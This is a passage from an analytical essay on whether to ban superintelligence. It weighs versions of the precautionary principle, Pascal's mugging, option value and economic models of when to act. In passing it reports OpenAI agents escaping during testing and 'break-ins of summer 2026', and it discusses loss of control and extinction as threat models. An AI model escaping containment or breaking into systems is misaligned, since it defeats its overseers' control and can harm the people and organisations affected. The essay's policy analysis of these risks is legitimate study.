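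Scher and colleagues argue that stopping AI development would also address mass unemployment and the misuse of more powerful systems, so people who don't fear a takeover might still support a ban. But a ban would do little about biased policing, because police could keep using the systems they have.

### Cheaper bans bite later

Campaigners can reduce these costs by letting people keep using current AI, as MIRI's plan would. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to adopt new technology, most of the economic benefit of today's models is still to come, and a freeze on new ones would do fairly little economic harm at first. Castro could reply that better models are easier to adopt because they need less supervision. The Sanders-Casar bill is stricter than MIRI's plan. On Schlangen's reading, it would make it illegal even to possess some of today's models.

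An expiry date would limit how long a mistake could last. If the supersonic rule had expired every ten years, officials would have had to defend it five times by 2025. Expiry wouldn't reduce the harm done in the first ten years, however, and a ban could lapse by accident.

Legislators could reduce the ban's burden most by prohibiting only superintelligence as the Statement defines it, without listing traits or limiting compute. The ban would then burden almost no one while the technology didn't exist, but it would also have little effect until a system was about to outperform everyone.

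| What the ban covers | What it would stop in 2026 | Cost if superintelligence is impossible | When it would bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the Statement's sense | nothing | almost none | when a system greatly outperforms everyone |
| Recursive self-improvement | some research that AI leads, depending on the definition | moderate | before superintelligence, if officials can tell how much of the work AI is doing |
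| Training above 10^25 operations | new leading models | high | at once, but less each year as algorithms improve |
| Any of the bill's six traits | probably many leading models, including existing ones | very high | at once |
| Training above 10^24 operations, plus research on algorithms | new models well below the leading ones, and some research | very high | at once |

The claim that a ban is free holds only for the first row. People who think superintelligence is impossible have no good reason to oppose that ban, but campaigners have little reason to want it. If-then duties involve the same trade-off, because a law tied to a capability that appears earlier will stop a larger amount of useful AI.

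## Whether precaution can justify a ban on a speculative danger

An early ban is fairly certain to have drawbacks, while the danger it guards against may not exist. The usual justification is that it is better to be safe than sorry. The formal version of this idea is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is not a reason to withhold protective action. Some of these rules support a ban much better than others.

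### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, when the environment is threatened with "serious or irreversible damage", governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Extended to AI, this would rule out the argument that governments should do nothing because nobody has proved superintelligence possible. It wouldn't show that a ban is cost-effective, so an opponent could accept Principle 15 and still think the Sanders-Casar bill costs too much.

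The standard example of a strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their statement says that people *should* take precautions against a threat even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* warns against reading this as a demand for absolute proof of safety. Innovators would have to meet some standard of evidence, but how high it should be is open to debate. Having to show that a product is safe also gives a company a reason to study the dangers, which it may prefer not to do if it can sell the product until someone else proves harm.

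In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that all these rules have the same three parts. The harm condition is the kind of damage that matters, the knowledge condition is how much evidence of it people need, and the remedy is what to do when both conditions hold. The Statement on Superintelligence fits this structure too.

| Rule | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
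| Rio, 1992 | serious or irreversible environmental damage | a threat, without full scientific certainty | don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | harm to health or the environment | a threat, even if cause and effect are not fully established | take precautions; the innovator bears the burden of proof |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | loss of safety or control (implied) | no scientific consensus that development will be safe | prohibit development |

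The Statement is a very strong version of the precautionary principle, because its prohibition applies by default, without anyone first having to present evidence of danger. Campaigners offer such evidence elsewhere, and they need to, because without that requirement the same rule would stop any new technology that scientists had not yet agreed about. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has suggested sharing the burden of proof. Opponents of an activity would provide some evidence that it could do serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would then have to provide information about it to get approval.

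### Whether precaution forbids the ban as well

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. He calls it "literally paralyzing" because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, a government that rejects nuclear power for fear of accidents may burn more coal, and the smoke will kill people.

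A ban on superintelligence also carries risks. It might delay cures, and enforcing it might start a war. The strong precautionary principle requires anyone who proposes a risky course of action to prove first that it is safe. Supporters of a ban can't prove that, so the principle would forbid both building superintelligence and banning it.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume nature is kinder than technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. It's easier to picture an AI agent breaking into a company than a patient dying because a ban delayed a drug. However, these habits don't settle which side is right, because they can also make people underestimate the danger of superintelligence, which has never hurt anyone and which few people can picture in detail.

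The philosopher Daniel Steel has a good reply to the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats the principle as a template. People choose the harm they want to prevent, then find the least demanding knowledge condition that lets them apply the rule without contradiction. A version of the rule can support a remedy only if the same version doesn't also recommend against it. If several remedies pass this test, people should choose the cheapest.

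One version of the precautionary principle would ban a technology if somebody can imagine how it might cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This version contradicts itself, because somebody can also imagine a ban leading to extinction, for example by preventing the one machine that could have saved humanity from an alien invasion. Requiring a scientifically plausible mechanism removes that objection to the ban. Delayed cures don't block the ban either. Many people could die waiting for them, but the delay would not end humanity or take away its control over its future.

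War is a harder case because MIRI's draft treaty would allow attacks on illegal projects, and an attack on a nuclear-armed country could plausibly lead to nuclear war. If we count nuclear war as a harm of the same kind, Steel's test rules out a ban enforced with air strikes, but probably not one enforced with inspections and fines.

So precaution can recommend a ban without also forbidding it, but the requirement to choose the least burdensome remedy is a serious constraint. If an if-then duty would prevent the same catastrophe with less burden, Steel's rule recommends that instead. To justify a ban, campaigners would have to show that less burdensome measures are likely to fail, for instance because tests won't detect the dangerous capability in time.

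### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that precaution conflicts with other principles of sensible decision-making. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains the proof and disputes it. Peterson assumes only that people can rank outcomes as more or less likely, but the idea is easier to follow with invented numbers for two AI policies:

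| | Great benefits | Modest benefits | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (fast) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Policy B (slow) | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The core of the argument has five steps:

1. Precaution says that if two policies could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, we should prefer the other. This applies only if neither catastrophe is so unlikely that we can ignore it.
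2. Peterson adds a condition about trade-offs. If great benefits become less likely and modest benefits more likely, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe makes up for this exactly.
3. Suppose that the change from Policy A to Policy B is an exact trade-off of this kind. The two policies are then equally good.
4. Policy B is much less likely to lead to catastrophe, so precaution says that it is better.
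5. Policy B can't be both better than Policy A and exactly as good.

The full proof also uses two standard assumptions about consistent preferences. Peterson concluded that we should give up precaution as a rule for choosing actions. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he would keep it as a guide to what decision-makers should believe, with a preference for false alarms over missed dangers. A legislator who followed this advice would lean towards believing that superintelligence is possible. Critics of such rules say that giving extra weight to frightening evidence will distort people's beliefs in the long run.

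Boyer-Kassem replies that we should drop the trade-off condition. Supporters of precaution think some outcomes are so bad that ordinary benefits can't make up for them, so they never accepted exact trade-offs between the two. On this view, the theorem only shows that precaution is inconsistent with a principle its supporters already reject.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's version of precaution considers only the most likely catastrophe for each option. Suppose a ban has a 5% chance of causing a war that kills everyone. Without the ban, superintelligence could kill everyone in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance. Under Peterson's rule, we would compare 5% with 2% and reject the ban, but any sensible supporter of precaution would compare 5% with the total risk of 10%.

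Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves a more general theorem that avoids most of these objections. It covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome, so the problem of adding up several catastrophes doesn't arise. It also replaces exact trade-offs with the much weaker assumption that, for at least one pair of options, it is acceptable to choose the one that is noticeably more likely to end in catastrophe.

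It is hard to deny that a large enough benefit could justify a noticeable increase in the risk of catastrophe. Governments allow laboratories to study deadly viruses, for example, partly because the work may lead to vaccines. Because Stewart's theorem relies on this weak assumption, it makes precaution very hard to defend as an absolute rule.

Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second. Legislators would take every credible estimate of the probabilities and keep only the policies that are the best choice on at least one of them. They would then choose the most cautious of those policies. Suppose that banning superintelligence is the best choice if the chance of disaster is above 1%, and allowing it is best otherwise. If credible estimates range from 0.01% to 90%, legislators would keep both policies in the first step and then choose the ban because it is more cautious.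 If every credible estimate is below 1%, they would discard the ban in the first step.

This seems a sensible way to combine the two ideas. But a single high estimate can decide the outcome, so the question becomes whose estimates are credible.

### Pascal's mugging

If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a ban, people can use the same reasoning to justify almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. Imagine that a stranger demands $5 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. Even if you think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that he can do it, that is still 1,000 deaths on average, so it seems that you should pay. If you lower your estimate to one in a quadrillion, he can threaten a million times as many people, and the average is again 1,000 deaths.

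Sceptics sometimes think campaigners are doing the same thing, with human extinction as the threat. Under one of Peterson's own formulations of precaution, we must remove every option that has some chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. If any probability above zero counts, this removes building superintelligence, banning it and ignoring the question, which leaves nothing to choose.

The usual solution is the *de minimis* principle, under which people ignore any risk below a certain probability. American regulators, for example, have often treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as negligible. Such a cut-off stops the mugger, but its result depends on how people divide up the danger. A risk of one in 100,000 is above the regulators' cut-off, but if we describe it as 20 separate scenarios of one in two million each, every scenario is below it.

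A different kind of cut-off is based on whether the danger is plausible. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else in precaution agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. This excludes the mugger's threat, since he gives no mechanism for it and changes it to suit your doubts. An unlikely danger can qualify, because scientists can have good arguments for how something could happen while doubting that it will.

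Most estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not tiny. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that David Krueger, who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Max Tegmark's figure is over 90%. Yudkowsky also considers disaster the likely result of building superintelligence, so his case for a ban doesn't depend on a tiny probability.

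Dean Ball's improvised figure of 0.01% is among the lowest anyone in the debate has given, but it is still 100 times the one-in-a-million cut-off. In Shapira's debate, Ball said he was optimistic partly because he doubts any leading company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. But a system can also escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

All these figures are personal judgments, and nobody has a good method for checking them. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is impossible can reject them all, but they would have to be extremely sure. If you are 99% confident that superintelligence is impossible, and think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if you are wrong, your overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Few of the arguments for impossibility justify even 99% confidence, so Pascal's mugging is a weak objection to a ban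 on superintelligence, though a much better one to the claim that a ban would be justified however unlikely the danger was.

### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought precaution could make people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. If people may try only what they already know to be harmless, they lose discoveries that would have protected them from other dangers. They also become poorer, and poor societies cope worse with disasters of every kind. He thought people who can't predict which disaster is coming should build up general resources rather than guard against one particular threat.

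Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of ITIF applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019. They argued that following the precautionary principle would lead to fewer AI products and slower adoption, which would hurt the economy and social progress. They wanted governments to encourage innovation by default and deal with specific harms as they appeared.

This is good advice for most AI. If a program that screens job applications turns out to be biased, its developer can fix it, and the company that used it can reconsider the people it rejected. But trial and error, like LeCun's iterative refinement, works only if people survive the errors. A narrow ban would still allow experiments with every weaker system. The argument is more convincing against the Sanders-Casar bill, which would stop many of those experiments.

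Some versions of precaution do count lost benefits. One is minimax regret, which the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke supported in 1993. The regret from a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice people could have made in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a ban costs 5 units, safe superintelligence would bring benefits worth 40, and a catastrophe would cost 100:

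| | Superintelligence is safe | It is impossible | It is dangerous and the ban works | It is dangerous and the ban fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result with a ban | −5 | −5 | −5 | −105 |
| Result without a ban | +40 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Regret from banning | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Regret from not banning | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 |

The largest regret from banning is 45 and the largest from not banning is 95, so this rule favours the ban. If the benefits of safe superintelligence were worth more than 90, the rule would favour allowing the technology. Making the ban conditional would reduce the largest regret from banning.

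The simplest form of worst-case reasoning, maximin, gives a different answer. It selects the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case is −100 without a ban and −105 with one, because people would bear the burden of the ban and suffer the catastrophe anyway. Maximin therefore rules out the ban, which seems perverse, since that burden is very small compared with the catastrophe the ban might prevent. Anyone who defends a ban by pointing to the worst case has to assume that the ban would work, or give some weight to the chance that it would.

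### Gardiner's core principle

Even when a ban would work, maximin can be far too cautious. Suppose one option will bring either 7 or 6 units of benefit, and another will bring either 15 or 5. Maximin requires the first option because its worst case is one unit better, even though the second could bring more than twice the benefit.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited maximin to special circumstances, in what is probably the most careful defence of precaution. In a 2006 article, he imagined a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second is clearly the sensible choice, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

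Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner proposed that people should follow maximin when four conditions hold:

- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that caution guarantees;
- the options that caution rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic.

**Probabilities.** This condition seems to hold for superintelligence, since informed people give figures from 0.01% to over 90%. But many people on both sides would have to deny it. Sceptics who call superintelligence impossible think they know that the probability is about zero, and Yudkowsky thinks he knows that it is high. Gardiner's principle is most useful to someone in the middle who doesn't trust either estimate. But if that person knows, for example, that the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 50%, ordinary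 cost-benefit analysis may already support a ban without maximin.

People dispute the **little to gain** condition most. A ban that covered only superintelligence in the Statement's sense would sacrifice almost nothing today, but it might eventually deprive people of cures for most diseases. Someone with a fatal illness would not call that a small loss. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Many people would say this about extinction. On this interpretation, the condition could hold even if the lost benefits were enormous, but critics of a ban could reject the claim that nothing outweighs a *risk* of extinction.

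Sunstein later raised a related problem. If people can remove a possible catastrophe with almost no sacrifice, they obviously should, and they hardly need a principle to justify it. In most real disputes, precaution requires a large sacrifice. Gardiner's principle is therefore easiest to apply when it is least needed, such as to a ban that affects nobody until superintelligence is nearly here.

**Unacceptable outcomes.** Almost everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable. But caution also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a ban might not, because a secret project could build superintelligence anyway or governments could use the inspections to control their citizens. A worldwide ban with reliable inspections is most likely to meet this condition, and a national ban is least likely to.

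**Realistic outcomes.** Jerry Kaplan would deny that this condition is met because he thinks a superintelligent machine would just wait for instructions. LeCun would probably deny it too, since he thinks weaker systems will fail first and give engineers time to learn. But experts can examine the mechanism behind the danger and, unlike with grey goo, well-funded companies are trying to build the technology.

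Gardiner's conditions don't prevent mistakes. He thought reasonable people could apply his principle to genetically modified crops, but people have eaten them for about 30 years without any sign of a catastrophe. The crops were cheap and nutritious, so caution did more harm than it first seemed to.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit our intuitions about caution better than a single principle does, and that we can't rank these practices from weak to strong. A captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout or keep further from the rocks, and none of these is just a weaker form of staying in port. Governments can likewise require approval for each step, watch for dangerous capabilities or slow all developers down, so a good argument for caution about superintelligence is not by itself an argument for a ban.

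### Sunstein's exception for catastrophes

Sunstein (2006), though a critic of strong precaution, argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even after allowing for its low probability. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of acting come now and the benefits come much later. And people sometimes know what could happen but can't assign probabilities to it.

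Sunstein's reason about politicians applies less neatly to superintelligence than to a danger such as climate change. If superintelligence is forty years away, legislators would impose costs on today's companies to benefit people who can't yet vote. If it is three years away, many of those legislators would still be in office when the danger arrived. The reason is therefore strongest when superintelligence is distant, which is when sceptics are most inclined to wait.

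In his more recent work, Sunstein warns that preventing AI's worst cases could also prevent extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He adds that a society could face many possible catastrophes at once, and if it spent whatever was necessary to eliminate one whose probability it didn't know, it might have nothing left for dangers that were less terrible but 90% likely. Mirror life, engineered pandemics and nuclear war all warrant some of the same money and attention. This is a strong objection to unlimited spending on any one danger, but a much weaker one to a ban whose main downside is that companies don't build something.

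Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, but only if it is imprudent to "wait and learn". He includes AI among his examples.

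## When waiting for evidence pays

Whether it is prudent to wait and learn depends on quantities that nobody knows well, but a rough calculation shows how much each one matters. A ban is worth having at all if

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

Here *p* is the chance that somebody will build superintelligence if no law prevents it, *r* is how much the ban would reduce the chance of catastrophe in that case, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the ban's total cost.

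This rule doesn't tell legislators when to act. Suppose they can decide on a ban now or in five years, and the lead time is five years, the median for the treaties discussed earlier. A ban decided now would take effect at the start of 2032, and a delayed one at the start of 2037. The delayed ban has a waiting window of ten years, but superintelligence would be unrestricted for the first five of them whatever legislators chose. So the delay adds only the danger of arrival between 2032 and 2036, and it saves only the cost of a ban in those years. The two are equal when

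$$q^* = \frac{c \times D}{r \times L}$$

where *c* is the ban's yearly cost and *D* is the length of the delay. If the chance of arrival in those five years is above *q\**, legislators should act now.

### The break-even point

To get a number, suppose the following:

- The ban costs 2% of world output a year. That is about $2 trillion, more than five times what the four biggest investors in AI spent on capital projects in 2025.
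- A catastrophe kills everyone, which counts as losing 100 years of world output. This is somewhat less than the figure we would get by taking the value that American regulators put on a life, scaling it to local incomes and applying it to everyone alive.
- Unrestricted superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, and the ban would halve that, so *r* is 5%.

Five years of the ban then cost 0.1 years of output, and *r* × *L* is 5 years of output, so the break-even chance is 2%.

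*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) includes a short-timeline forecast from an AI Futures Project author, who gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If superintelligence follows two years later, it has a 60% chance of arriving before 2032 and a 20% chance of arriving from 2032 through 2036. This is ten times the break-even point.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much slower progress. Its figures imply about a 20% chance of reaching its milestone by the end of 2039. Spread evenly, that is roughly 7% for 2032–2036, but the chance of superintelligence in those years is probably lower because the milestone is weaker. A sceptic who is 90% sure that superintelligence is impossible, and otherwise accepts the panel's figures, would put the chance at about 0.7%.

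| Forecast | Chance of arrival before 2032 | Chance of arrival in 2032–2036 | Better choice if break-even is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.7% | 0.7% | wait |
| Expert panel | 7% | 7% | ban now |
| Short timeline | 60% | 20% | ban now |

A legislator who thinks the sceptic is 90% likely to be right, and the short-timeline forecaster 10% likely, should use the weighted average of their forecasts. This is about 2.6%, just enough to favour acting now.

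The table also shows that if timelines are short, superintelligence would probably arrive before even an immediate ban took effect. People who expect short timelines should therefore care more about shortening the ban's lead time than about anything else in the calculation.

The other numbers matter as much as the dates. If a narrower ban cost only 0.1% of world output a year and worked equally well, the break-even chance would fall to 0.1%, and even the sceptic should want it now. But if the chance of catastrophe were Dean Ball's improvised 0.01%, the 2% ban wouldn't be worth having early even if superintelligence were certain to arrive. Counting future generations would raise *L* enormously. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about the distant future would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an almost negligible risk of extinction.

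### Option value

So far the calculation has ignored the main reason for waiting, which is that people might learn something. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed how to include this in decisions such as whether to develop wild land. If you leave the land alone, you can still build on it later, but you can't get the wilderness back once you build. The chance to learn more before an irreversible step therefore has a value of its own, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

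Suppose building superintelligence now would bring 2 units of benefit at once. After that, there is a 70% chance it would turn out well and bring 10 more units, and a 30% chance it would turn out badly and do 20 units of harm. Nobody could undo either outcome. Building now is worth 2 + 7 − 6 = 3 units on average. If people waited and learned nothing, they would face the same gamble without the early benefit, which is worth 1 unit. But if they found out in the meantime how it would turn out, they would build only in the good case, and waiting would be worth 7 units on average. The 6 units that learning adds are the option value, and they make waiting the better choice.

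Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility alone doesn't make waiting the better choice. In this example, an early benefit of more than 6 units would still justify building at once.

The same logic can count against a ban. The OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that the costs of a policy may also be irreversible, as with fishing fleets, whose trawlers are hard to convert to other uses. Repealing a law is easier than converting a trawler, but the American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted 52 years.

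Suppose an early ban that proved unnecessary stayed in force for 30 years after 2037, wasting another 0.6 years of world output. Suppose also that legislators who waited until 2032 were sure to have clear evidence by then, with an even chance that it would show the ban to be unnecessary. Waiting would then save an average of 0.3 years of output in addition to the earlier 0.1, and the break-even chance of arrival would rise from 2% to 8%. The short-timeline forecaster should still want a ban now, but someone who accepts the panel's 7% should narrowly prefer to wait.

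This result depends on the evidence arriving in time. If it is unlikely to be clear by 2032, waiting gains much less:

| Chance that the evidence is clear by 2032 | Break-even chance of arrival in 2032–2036 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 3.2% |
| 0% | 2% |

At 20%, the panel's forecast again favours acting now. It's hard to think of evidence that would clearly show superintelligence is far away. A run of disappointing models would help, but the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how quickly such a run could end. A sound proof that superintelligence is impossible would be better evidence, but nobody has one.

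Legislators can avoid part of this dilemma, because most of the ban's drawbacks begin only when it takes effect. If they started negotiating now and reviewed the evidence before 2032, they could learn more during the time it takes to prepare the ban. This would work badly if officials found it hard to abandon a treaty they had spent five years negotiating, but abandoning it would still be easier than repealing one already in force.

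### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), two MIT economists model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. Their main example uses these assumptions:

- There is a 20% chance that the technology will turn out to be disastrous. If so, the disaster comes after 20 years on average.
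- The damage grows with the technology's capabilities and is one to five times what the affected sector produces with it.
- When the disaster strikes, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back.
- People learn simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes them more confident that there won't be one.

After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. It is best to adopt the technology first where it would do the least damage, then elsewhere as confidence grows. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

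If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower with the better technology because the damage grows faster too. Faster growth also makes the distant future more important relative to the next few years, so a delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit.

Different assumptions would weaken or reverse this advice. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner, though still gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, and that early adoption in a few sectors might be worthwhile if it teaches people how to use the technology safely.

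The model is about adoption, so it supports a gradual rollout much better than a ban on development. Its planner learns from years without a disaster because one could have become apparent in any of them, whether or not anyone had adopted the technology. Under a successful ban, no superintelligence would exist, so twenty years without a disaster would provide no evidence about whether it was safe. People would have to learn from research on weaker systems.

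Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), where people can discover harm only by using AI. Suppose AI brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does 4 units of harm in both. Full adoption in the first period loses 0.2 units on average, but it reveals whether the harm is real, so people can stop using AI in the second period if it is. The second period is then worth 0.7 units on average, or 0.63 if people value it at 90% of the first. This outweighs the expected loss in the first period, so adopting AI at once is worthwhile.

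If people couldn't stop, full adoption would lose 0.38 units over the two periods. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that society would survive, such as misinformation and job losses. The argument works for those harms, but for superintelligence it has the same weakness as LeCun's iterative refinement, because people have to survive a harm to learn from it.

Ball's claim that researchers must build much of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe is a version of Gans's assumption. Fisher and Hanemann accept that if people can learn only by going ahead, this strengthens the case for *some* development. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is. But they ask how much development the learning requires. Drilling one exploratory well doesn't commit a company to developing an oil field, and researchers might likewise learn a lot from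 experiments on weaker systems without producing a superintelligence.

### Lives lost to delay

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest case that delay could be deadly. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

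In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. With it, if all goes well, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately then gives people more years on average than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%:

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

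A high acceptable risk doesn't mean that launching immediately is best, because safety research could reduce the risk first. Let *P* be the risk today and *s* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best delay in years is then

$$t^* = \frac{1}{s} \ln\!\left(\frac{P\,(m_0 + s)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

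or zero if this comes out negative. Some examples:

| Risk if launched today | Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 1% | none |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years |

Long delays are best when safety research makes steady but not rapid progress. If the research hardly progresses, people die during the delay for little gain in safety, and if it progresses quickly, a long delay isn't needed.

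In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. If so, the best policy is often to reach that point quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. He also fears that a temporary ban could become permanent.

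This is a serious argument against an early ban, but it assumes that researchers can contain a finished system while they study it, which the break-ins of summer 2026 make doubtful. The model also counts only people alive now. Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. He says the new paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*).

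Delaying AI makes it safer only if safety research works. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk of losing control below a fixed limit and to delay AI by no more than a year. In the main scenario, safety research has to make the most advanced system about 57 times less dangerous within 30 months. That takes at least 17 months at the assumed rate of progress, even if a company devotes all its compute to safety. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator can't keep both promises. Nobody has measured how productive it is, so a legislator who wants a short pause is also assuming that safety research will be productive enough.

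### If superintelligence is impossible

None of these models includes the possibility that nobody can ever build superintelligence. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a technology that already exists, Gan with an AI that can replace a company's programmers, and Bostrom with systems that will be ready within 20 years.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does not fill this gap, although it includes a measure of "technological uncertainty", described as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The paper models two countries that can either race to superintelligence or pause. In its equations, their chances of winning always add up to 100%, so somebody always builds it, and the measure captures doubt about who will win. More of this uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. If the countries are level and the winner takes everything, each will pause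 if the other does, provided a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that figure to about 0.8.

In the break-even calculation, any chance that superintelligence is impossible scales down the chance that it arrives. At a break-even point of 2%, someone who otherwise accepts the panel's 7% would have to be more than about 70% sure that superintelligence is impossible before waiting became the better choice. Someone who otherwise accepts the short-timeline forecast would have to be more than 90% sure.

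If superintelligence is impossible, most of the harm that Bostrom attributes to delay also disappears, because nobody could ever build a superintelligence that cures ageing. A sceptic who believes this can still object to losing useful software, but can't also count the 170,000 people who die each day as victims of the delay.
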